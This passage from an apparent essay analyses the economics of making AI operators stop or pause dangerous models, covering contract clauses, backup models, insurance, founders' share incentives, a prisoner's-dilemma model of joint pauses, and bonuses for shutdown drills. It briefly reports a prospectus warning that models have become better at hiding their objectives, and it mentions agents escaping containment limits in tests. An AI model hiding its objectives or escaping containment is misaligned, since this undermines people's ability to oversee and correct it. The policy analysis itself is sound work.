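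Customers' dependence has grown. By September 2026, about 250 customers had each brought Anthropic more than $10 million over the previous year, and more than 11,900 had each brought in at least $100,000. Competition has grown too. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which suggests that its customers have alternatives.

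The June withdrawal does not seem to have driven away many customers. Fortune had warned that foreign customers might turn to models from their own countries, but Anthropic's total sales rose 47% in the following quarter. Growth was down from 144% the quarter before, though Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to weaker models and customers' dislike of Fable's data-retention rules. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, so its withdrawal was a mild test of how customers react to losing a model they depend on. Operators have little experience of suddenly withdrawing a model that businesses have relied on for a year.

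O'Brien and colleagues suggested that companies might need regulation, industry standards or financial incentives to use a shutdown properly. The bank example shows how three arrangements would change the cost. Suppose the operator's contracts also require it to pay customers $30 million for every day without the model, or $420 million over 14 days.

| Arrangement | Cost of the stop to the operator | Does the operator gain by stopping? |
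|---|---|---|
| Operator compensates customers | $1.19 billion | No |
| Contracts allow suspension without damages | $770 million | No |
| The same, with a backup model that keeps 80% of sales | $154 million | Yes |
| The same, with insurance for 90% of lost income and no backup | $77 million | Yes |

### Contracts that allow a suspension

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers reserve the right in their customer contracts to restrict or withdraw a model. Such a clause would save the operator in the example $420 million, and its customers would bear that loss instead.

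Most customers might accept this risk for a small discount. If there is a 5% chance of a 14-day stop each year, they lose $21 million a year on average. They pay the operator $55 million a day, or about $20 billion a year, so a price cut of roughly 0.1% would compensate them. A hospital or bank with far more to lose than the average customer would want a larger discount or a guaranteed backup.

The clause creates moral hazard. The operator no longer pays for its customers' losses, so it has less reason to test a model before release or repair it quickly. It might also describe an ordinary business decision as a safety stop, for example when it wants to move computing power from customers to its own research. The contract could limit these risks by protecting only stops that follow a recorded warning, requiring the operator to refund fees for days without service, and making damages payable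 again after 14 days.

Compensating customers in full creates a different moral hazard. A travel company that knows the developer will cover its losses has little reason to keep a second supplier or train staff to take bookings by hand. Preparing for an interruption often costs customers less than compensating them would cost the developer, so there is a good case for leaving customers with part of the loss.

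### Falling back on an older model

An operator can also switch customers to an older, safer model while it repairs the new one. In the example, the operator would stop without legal pressure if the backup kept more than 74% of sales.

Operators already switch to weaker models on a small scale, as when Fable 5's filters pass a request to one. To withdraw a model completely, an operator has to keep an older one in working order, and customers have to accept worse results. The operator may need little extra hardware, because it can run the older model on the chips that the withdrawn one was using. But the operator and its customers need to practise the switch before an emergency, because instructions that a business has tuned for one model may work badly on another.

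The older model may have the same weakness as the new one, so O'Brien and colleagues list removing earlier versions as a possible response. They also suggest a list of approved customers, such as emergency services, who would keep access when everyone else loses it. But in one of their imagined cases, the developer rejects this because attackers could break into the approved customers' accounts. The developer instead cuts off everyone and helps the most critical customers switch to less capable systems or human staff.

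A good backup makes it cheaper to withdraw a faulty model, so an operator may be more willing to release a model that might be faulty. This matters a great deal if the first sign of a fault is a disaster, but little if engineers usually find faults early enough for the operator to switch models before any harm occurs.

### Warning customers in advance

Advance notice gives customers time to prepare, which reduces their losses. Customers pay for that preparation, but everyone the model might harm bears the extra risk from keeping it on during the notice period. If the 2% chance of an attack on the banks is spread evenly over 14 days, each day of notice adds about $143 million of expected harm. The operator bears only $14 million of that and earns $55 million, so it would willingly give customers long notice and could use their needs as an excuse for delay.

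Advance notice therefore works better for planned changes, such as Character.AI ending open-ended chats for under-18s, than for emergencies. To prepare for urgent dangers, a developer can tell customers when they sign up that it may withdraw a model within minutes, and rehearse the withdrawal with them. Sharma advises companies that buy AI to negotiate notice of any important change in the protections they were promised, a right to have problems fixed and, where feasible, a way to end the contract.

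### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI learned in August 2025 how strongly users can resist the withdrawal of a model. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT without warning. It did this to replace a confusing menu of models with one system, not for safety reasons. Businesses that had connected their own software to GPT-4o could still use it.

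Many users protested immediately. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others missed its warmer manner or felt they had lost a companion. Within about a day, Altman said that paying subscribers would get the model back, and later acknowledged that removing models so suddenly had been a mistake.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced the final retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, set for 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on any given day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. Thousands signed petitions to keep the model, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

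The two weeks' notice may have helped, but it also helped that most people had moved to newer models over six months. OpenAI had also given those models more of the warmth that users missed. An operator facing an urgent danger could not wait six months. Users might be more understanding if the operator explained the danger, although those attached to the model may not believe the explanation.

Demand for a model is also a poor indicator of its safety. The same month OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued the company, alleging that the model had encouraged his suicide. If OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o for safety reasons, the same protests would have pressured whoever had to approve its return.

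### Insuring the lost income

Liability insurance pays the people an AI system harms. Another kind of policy could pay the operator for sales it loses by stopping the system. Some cyber insurance policies already cover a company's lost income when it shuts down its own systems to contain an attack.

The right amount of cover depends on how much of the harm the operator would bear. The operator in the example bears 10% of the harm from an attack, so it should also bear 10% of the cost of stopping. It then weighs its $77 million share of that cost against its $200 million share of the expected harm, and makes the same choice as someone who counted all the costs and all the harm. If the insurer paid for everything, the operator would stop for the slightest risk, or even invent a fault when sales were poor.

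But this operator would not buy the policy voluntarily. If the insurer charges the expected claim plus 25%, the premium is about $43 million a year, and the operator's own share of the cost of stops adds nearly $4 million. Without insurance, it would ignore the warnings, which costs it an expected $10 million a year in harm. Someone would have to require the cover or subsidise it by about $37 million a year. Since using the switch properly is worth $61.5 million a year to society, a subsidy could be worthwhile.

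Insuring pauses can also make an operator careless. Suppose better testing before release costs $15 million a year and halves the yearly chance of a serious warning, from 5% to 2.5%. An uninsured operator that must obey an order to stop saves about $19 million a year on average by testing, so it pays for the tests. With 90% of its losses insured, it saves only $2 million and skips the tests. The insurer could restore the incentive by halving the premium for operators that do the tests. An operator free to ignore warnings would save only $5 million by testing, so it would skip the tests even without insurance, and insuring it does little additional harm.

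Large operators would have trouble finding this much cover. The policy in the example would pay $693 million, more than the $400 million to $500 million that the Aon executive thought insurers could absorb from one AI company. According to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. A pause costs far less than a catastrophe, but insuring 90 days of all Anthropic's sales would still require more than $16 billion of cover.

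Rivals could pay part of the cost through a shared fund. When one operator stops for two weeks, some of its customers buy from its rivals instead, so those rivals could contribute some of their extra profit without being worse off. Each operator would have to trust the others not to stop unnecessarily to collect the money, much as it would in an agreement to pause together.

Taxpayers are the other possible source, at least when a government orders the stop. Many governments already pay farmers for animals they order killed during a disease outbreak, partly so that farmers will report sick animals quickly. These payments can create moral hazard. Some US poultry farms had repeated bird flu outbreaks and were compensated each time. At the end of 2024 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring large farms that had already had an outbreak to pass an audit of their disease precautions before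 they could be paid for another. A government that compensated AI operators could similarly pay only those that had passed unannounced shutdown drills and promptly reported warning signs.

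## Do such incentives survive great wealth, rivals and catastrophic risk?

Compensation for pauses and bonuses for successful drills work only if money can influence whoever decides whether to stop a system. The founders of a leading AI company may be too rich for a bonus to sway them. They also compete with rivals who may not stop, and the worst accidents might leave nobody to collect a penalty. Payment can also backfire if people who would have stopped a system out of duty start to see stopping it as optional work that earns extra pay.

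### Founders with $20 billion each

The $200,000 drill bonus equals 2% of the wealth of a manager who owns $10 million in shares. For an Anthropic founder, whose shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price, it equals about 0.001%. To reach 2% of the founder's wealth, the bonus would have to be about $400 million a year.

Wealth does not make the founder indifferent to the share price, though. Economists often assume that people care about the percentage by which their wealth changes, so that losing a tenth of it hurts a billionaire about as much as a millionaire. In the earlier example, stopping the system cut the share price by 3% and a disaster cut it by 60%. Someone who thinks in percentages and has everything invested in the company would stop once the chance of a disaster exceeded

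*ln(0.97) ÷ ln(0.40) = 3.3%*

where *ln* is the natural logarithm. The answer is the same for $10 million of shares and for $20 billion. A fixed bonus loses its force as people get richer, but the conflict of interest that comes from owning shares does not.

The seven founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares might weaken that conflict. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the Associated Press valued the pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. But Anthropic's prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. They also cannot yet sell most of the shares, and may have to wait up to a year from the listing to do so.

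The founders could also honour the pledge in full and remain very rich. When they announced it in January 2026, Forbes estimated each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion (Fortune, 2026). At the offer price, the 20% that each would keep was worth about $4 billion, more than Forbes's January estimate of their total wealth.

Dario Amodei has already given away some of his shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, found that 4.6 million of the 245 million shares listed under his name are in donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity. He no longer owns those shares but still votes them. They were worth about $380 million at the offer price, roughly 2% of his holding.

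Whether a pledge weakens the financial motive depends on how much the founder cares about the charities. A 3% fall in the share price would cost a founder $600 million, with $120 million coming from the founder's own future wealth and $480 million from the charities'. A founder who gives mainly for reputation may worry only about the $120 million. But a sincere donor may worry about all $600 million, and may find it easier to justify a risk taken for the sick or the poor than one taken for a larger house. The company's own giving also depends on the share price. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to its charitable fund each time the company's value rises by half.

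A consistent altruist would also count the people a disaster would harm. But the charities' loss from stopping is certain and easy to calculate, while the harm from continuing depends on a disputed estimate.

The pledge does not reduce the founders' control. Through a company they own together, they hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and, as Anthropic states in its prospectus, no economic rights. A founder keeps a say in how to cast those votes by retaining 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, points out that a founder could therefore give away 98% of their stake and still help decide how to vote. That founder would have little money at risk in a shutdown, but might still want to lead the most important company in the field, or believe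 that the world is safer if that company stays ahead.

People with those motives are better influenced through their authority than through their pay. A board could rule that an executive who restarts a system without the required approvals loses the right to approve releases for a year. That would matter much more to a founder than a fine. The rule would be hard to enforce at Anthropic if the founders and employees can overrule the trust that elects most of the board. But the seven founders rely on other people to write the alerts, test the off switch and work the night shift. Pay can influence those people, and the founders can act on a warning only if they hear of it.

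### Penalties nobody could collect

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A bankrupt operator at least leaves some assets for its victims, but after the worst disasters there might be no court left to award damages or board to cancel deferred pay.

The decision-makers would die in such disasters too, but that doesn't remove the need for a penalty, because each of them bears only a tiny part of the harm. Suppose the manager with $10 million in shares would lose $300,000 by stopping a system, and counts their own death as a loss of $30 million. Stopping is then in the manager's interest only if the chance of a fatal catastrophe exceeds 1%.

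The threshold for society is far lower. If stopping the system costs $770 million, and we value each of eight billion lives at only $1 million, stopping is worthwhile once it lowers the chance of extinction by about one in ten million. A selfish manager who fully believed a warning that the chance of extinction was one in a thousand would still leave the system on.

Some decision-makers report much greater fears than that. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. A person can hold that view and keep building without contradiction, because the calculation about whether to stop includes only the risk that a particular stop would remove. If a rival would train a similar model two months later, a stop by Anthropic might remove very little risk. Amodei also argues that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how, so a careful company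 at the front can reduce it.

Much of the dispute is therefore over the facts of how likely the harm is and how much one company would reduce it by stopping. Pay matters here mainly because it affects what people believe. A founder who would lose $600 million by stopping has a reason to believe that stopping would achieve nothing, and the experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that people seldom notice such a bias in themselves. Weak evidence makes it easier to hold such a belief. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result".

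The best answer to uncollectable penalties is to tie financial incentives to what people do before a disaster. A company can collect the $360,000 penalty for ignoring a serious warning whether or not any harm follows, and a regulator can fine an operator for a failed drill while both still exist.

A company can also pay evaluators for accurate forecasts of smaller events. Suppose an evaluator forecasts whether an agent will get past a containment limit in next month's test, and the company deducts from their bonus

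*$100,000 × (forecast − result)²*

where the result is 1 if the agent gets past the limit and 0 if it does not. An evaluator who privately thinks the chance is 20% expects to lose $16,000 by saying so, and $18,250 by saying 5%. Honesty pays best, but only by $2,250, so an evaluator who could lose $120,000 on shares would still have a reason to shade the forecast. The scheme suits evaluators paid in cash. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction this way, though a long record of accurate forecasts about containment would help a board decide whose judgement to trust on larger dangers.

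### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to pause work on a dangerous model. In each pair of numbers, the first is the first company's gain and the second is the other company's.

| | Second company pauses | Second company continues |
|---|---|---|
| **First company pauses** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| **First company continues** | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

If the second company pauses, the first gets 10 by continuing and 8 by pausing. If the second continues, the first gets 5 by continuing and 3 by pausing. Continuing is better by 2 in both cases, and the second company faces the same choice. Both therefore continue and get 5 each, although each would get 8 if both paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

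A reward of more than 2 for pausing makes pausing the better choice whatever the rival does. With a reward of 2.1, a company that pauses gets 10.1 if its rival also pauses, compared with 10 for continuing. If its rival continues, it gets 5.1 for pausing, compared with 5 for continuing.

One company's shareholders would not fund such a reward alone. Suppose they promised 2.1 to executives who otherwise care only about the company's result. The executives would pause. If the rival continued, the shareholders would be left with 0.9 (3 minus the reward) instead of the 5 they would get if their company continued too. If the rival also paused, they would be left with 5.9 instead of the 10 they would get if their company continued. The reward moves money from shareholders to executives without making the pause more profitable for the company.

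If both groups of shareholders paid the reward, each would keep 5.9, more than the 5 they get from racing. But each group would do even better by quietly cancelling its own reward after the other had committed. They need someone who can hold both to the bargain. A government could pay both companies to pause, at a cost of 4.2. It could instead impose a fine of 2.1 on any company that didn't pause. If both obeyed, nobody would pay the fine and each company would have 8.

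Companies that meet repeatedly may manage without a government. Suppose each promises to pause as long as the other does, and to continue forever once the other breaks the promise. A company that cheats gets 10 once and 5 in every later round. If *d* is the chance that there will be another round, keeping the promise is at least as good when

*8 ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 10 + 5d ÷ (1 − d)*

which is true when *d* is at least 0.4. Each company also has to be able to see whether the other has really paused. And the promise fails if a single round might decide the whole contest, since the winner would not then have to fear the loser's response.

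AI companies have some reason to think that one round might be decisive. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and the company is telling investors that it will lose to its rivals without this.

The figure of 3 for pausing alone may also be too low. Anthropic's shares rose after it delayed a training run by six weeks. If a company that paused alone got 6 instead, it would do better to pause when its rival continued (6 against 5) and to continue when its rival paused (10 against 8). We would then expect one company to pause while the other raced, which is safer than both racing but still leaves a dangerous model in development.

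### Proposals to slow down together

Employees of the leading companies described their position in similar terms. In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, they published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, and more than 1,200 people had signed within a day or so (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure" (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

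On 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Endorsements are weak evidence of what a company will do. In the game, each company does best by continuing while its rival pauses, so even one that intends to race has a reason to praise pausing.

Amodei's essay of that month divides the problem into three steps:

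- Each company gives outside evaluators access like that of an employee, so that others can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. In the two-company game, this step lets a rival see whether a promise has been kept, which repeated cooperation depends on, but it does not make pausing more profitable. Amodei wrote that some forms of the second step are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is one likely reason, since an agreement between rivals to delay products can look like a cartel.

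His November essay proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and broader limits on the pace of development. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The game would lead us to expect this gap from a company that takes the danger seriously but fears its rivals, because such a company will accept a short delay alone but a longer one only if the others accept it too.

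A US law would not bind Chinese companies. Suppose a foreign rival's progress during a joint pause lowers each American company's result from 8 to 6, and nothing else changes. Pausing together is still better than racing, but a fine would now have to exceed 4 to prevent cheating. If the result of pausing fell below 5, both American companies would rather race. The case for a joint pause therefore depends partly on how long it lasts and how far behind the foreign rival is.

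The government also has a stake in AI's success. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to hopes for AI, so officials who enforced a long pause might be blamed for a crash. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the Democrats who take over Congress in January to be more willing to act than the Republicans were, though the White House may resist.

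### The charge of regulatory capture

Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself, often by keeping competitors out. Anthropic has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

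Anthropic would benefit from the rules it wants, but that proves little. In the game, a law that makes both companies pause raises each one's result from 5 to 8, so even a purely selfish company would support it. A better test is how the rules would affect companies that did not write them. An off switch that costs $10 million a year to maintain would take 10% of the revenue of a company with $100 million in sales, but about 0.015% of Anthropic's. Requiring both companies to maintain one would therefore protect Anthropic from competition by the smaller one. The AI Kill Switch Act and most of California's SB 53 avoid this by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

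A speed limit needs a different check, which is whom it delays. If every company has to wait the same number of days, the leader keeps its lead. If only the most capable models trigger a wait, followers can catch up during the wait, so a leader that supports the rule is accepting a real loss.

### Should one company shut down anyway?

Some people who fear AI argue that a leading company should close without waiting for its rivals, and announce that its technology might end the human race and that nobody knows how to make it safe. Governments would find this warning hard to ignore because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be giving up a fortune to make it. Its rivals could also no longer claim that nobody else was willing to stop.

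In the game, a company that closes gives up even the payoff of 3 it would get from pausing alone. Closing makes sense only for someone who cares about the rest of the world and thinks closing would change what others do. It might not, because the company's customers could move to rivals within days and sceptics might call the announcement a failing company's excuse, though that would be harder to believe of Anthropic or OpenAI than of a small developer. The world would also lose whatever safety research the company was doing.

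To meet that last objection, the company could instead stop building stronger models and spend everything on safety research and on persuading others to slow down, until its money ran out. Without any sales, Anthropic's $131 billion would cover operating expenses at the third-quarter rate for almost two years, or for about one year if it also had to pay for its computing commitments.

This would have to come from conviction, because no pay scheme could compensate the founders for shares worth $140 billion at the offer price. Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders cannot check a promise that depends on the company's beliefs, though they could if Anthropic named the test results that would change those beliefs.

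### When payment displaces duty

Conviction also matters further down the company, and money may weaken it. The best-known evidence comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. For *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten centres for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind when they didn't. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected ten or more minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

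Late arrivals at the six centres roughly doubled over the next few weeks, with no similar rise at the other four. When the six centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, lateness stayed at the higher level. Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and that the fine turned the teacher's time into something they could buy. They also suggested that parents had not known what the centre would do about lateness, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a small charge.

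Six centres in one city are a small sample, and the fine was very low compared with a parking ticket, which cost 75 shekels at the time. Another experiment by the same two economists suggests that the amount matters a lot. They gave 160 students a 50-question test and paid everyone 60 shekels for coming. Students promised nothing more averaged 28 correct answers. Those promised an extra tenth of a shekel per correct answer averaged 23, and those promised one or three shekels averaged about 34.

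The type of task matters too. Psychologists Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan reviewed 128 experiments in 1999 and found that people who expected a material reward for an interesting task were less likely to continue it voluntarily afterwards. Unexpected rewards did not have this effect, and praise tended to increase interest.

Blood donation was long the standard example of a duty that payment would undermine. In a Swedish experiment published in 2008, an offer of about $7 cut the share of women willing to become donors from roughly half to under a third, though it had no clear effect on men. The drop disappeared when the women could give the money to charity. But in 2013, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field studies of 19 rewards offered to real donors and found that 18 had increased donations. It seems that payment can displace a sense of duty, but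 that a large enough or well-designed reward can usually outweigh this effect.

For AI operators, a token payment for stopping a system looks like the worst choice. An engineer who would have stopped a dangerous agent out of duty might decide that a $500 bonus is not worth an argument with the product manager. The hold-harmless payment of $180,000 is less likely to have this effect, because it is large and only replaces part of what the manager loses. A company can also thank an engineer publicly after a justified stop, without promising anything in advance.

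Fines on companies carry the same danger. The operator in the bank example could treat the AI Kill Switch Act's fine of $20 million a day as the price of continuing. Contempt fines that double daily, or a ban on selling the model, are harder to treat as a price.

The objection that payment displaces duty is weaker for managers who already own shares. Parents in Haifa paid nothing for being late before the fine, but a manager who would lose $300,000 by stopping a system has had a financial reason to keep it running since the company granted the shares. A payment that cancels this loss may let duty influence the decision more than it did before.
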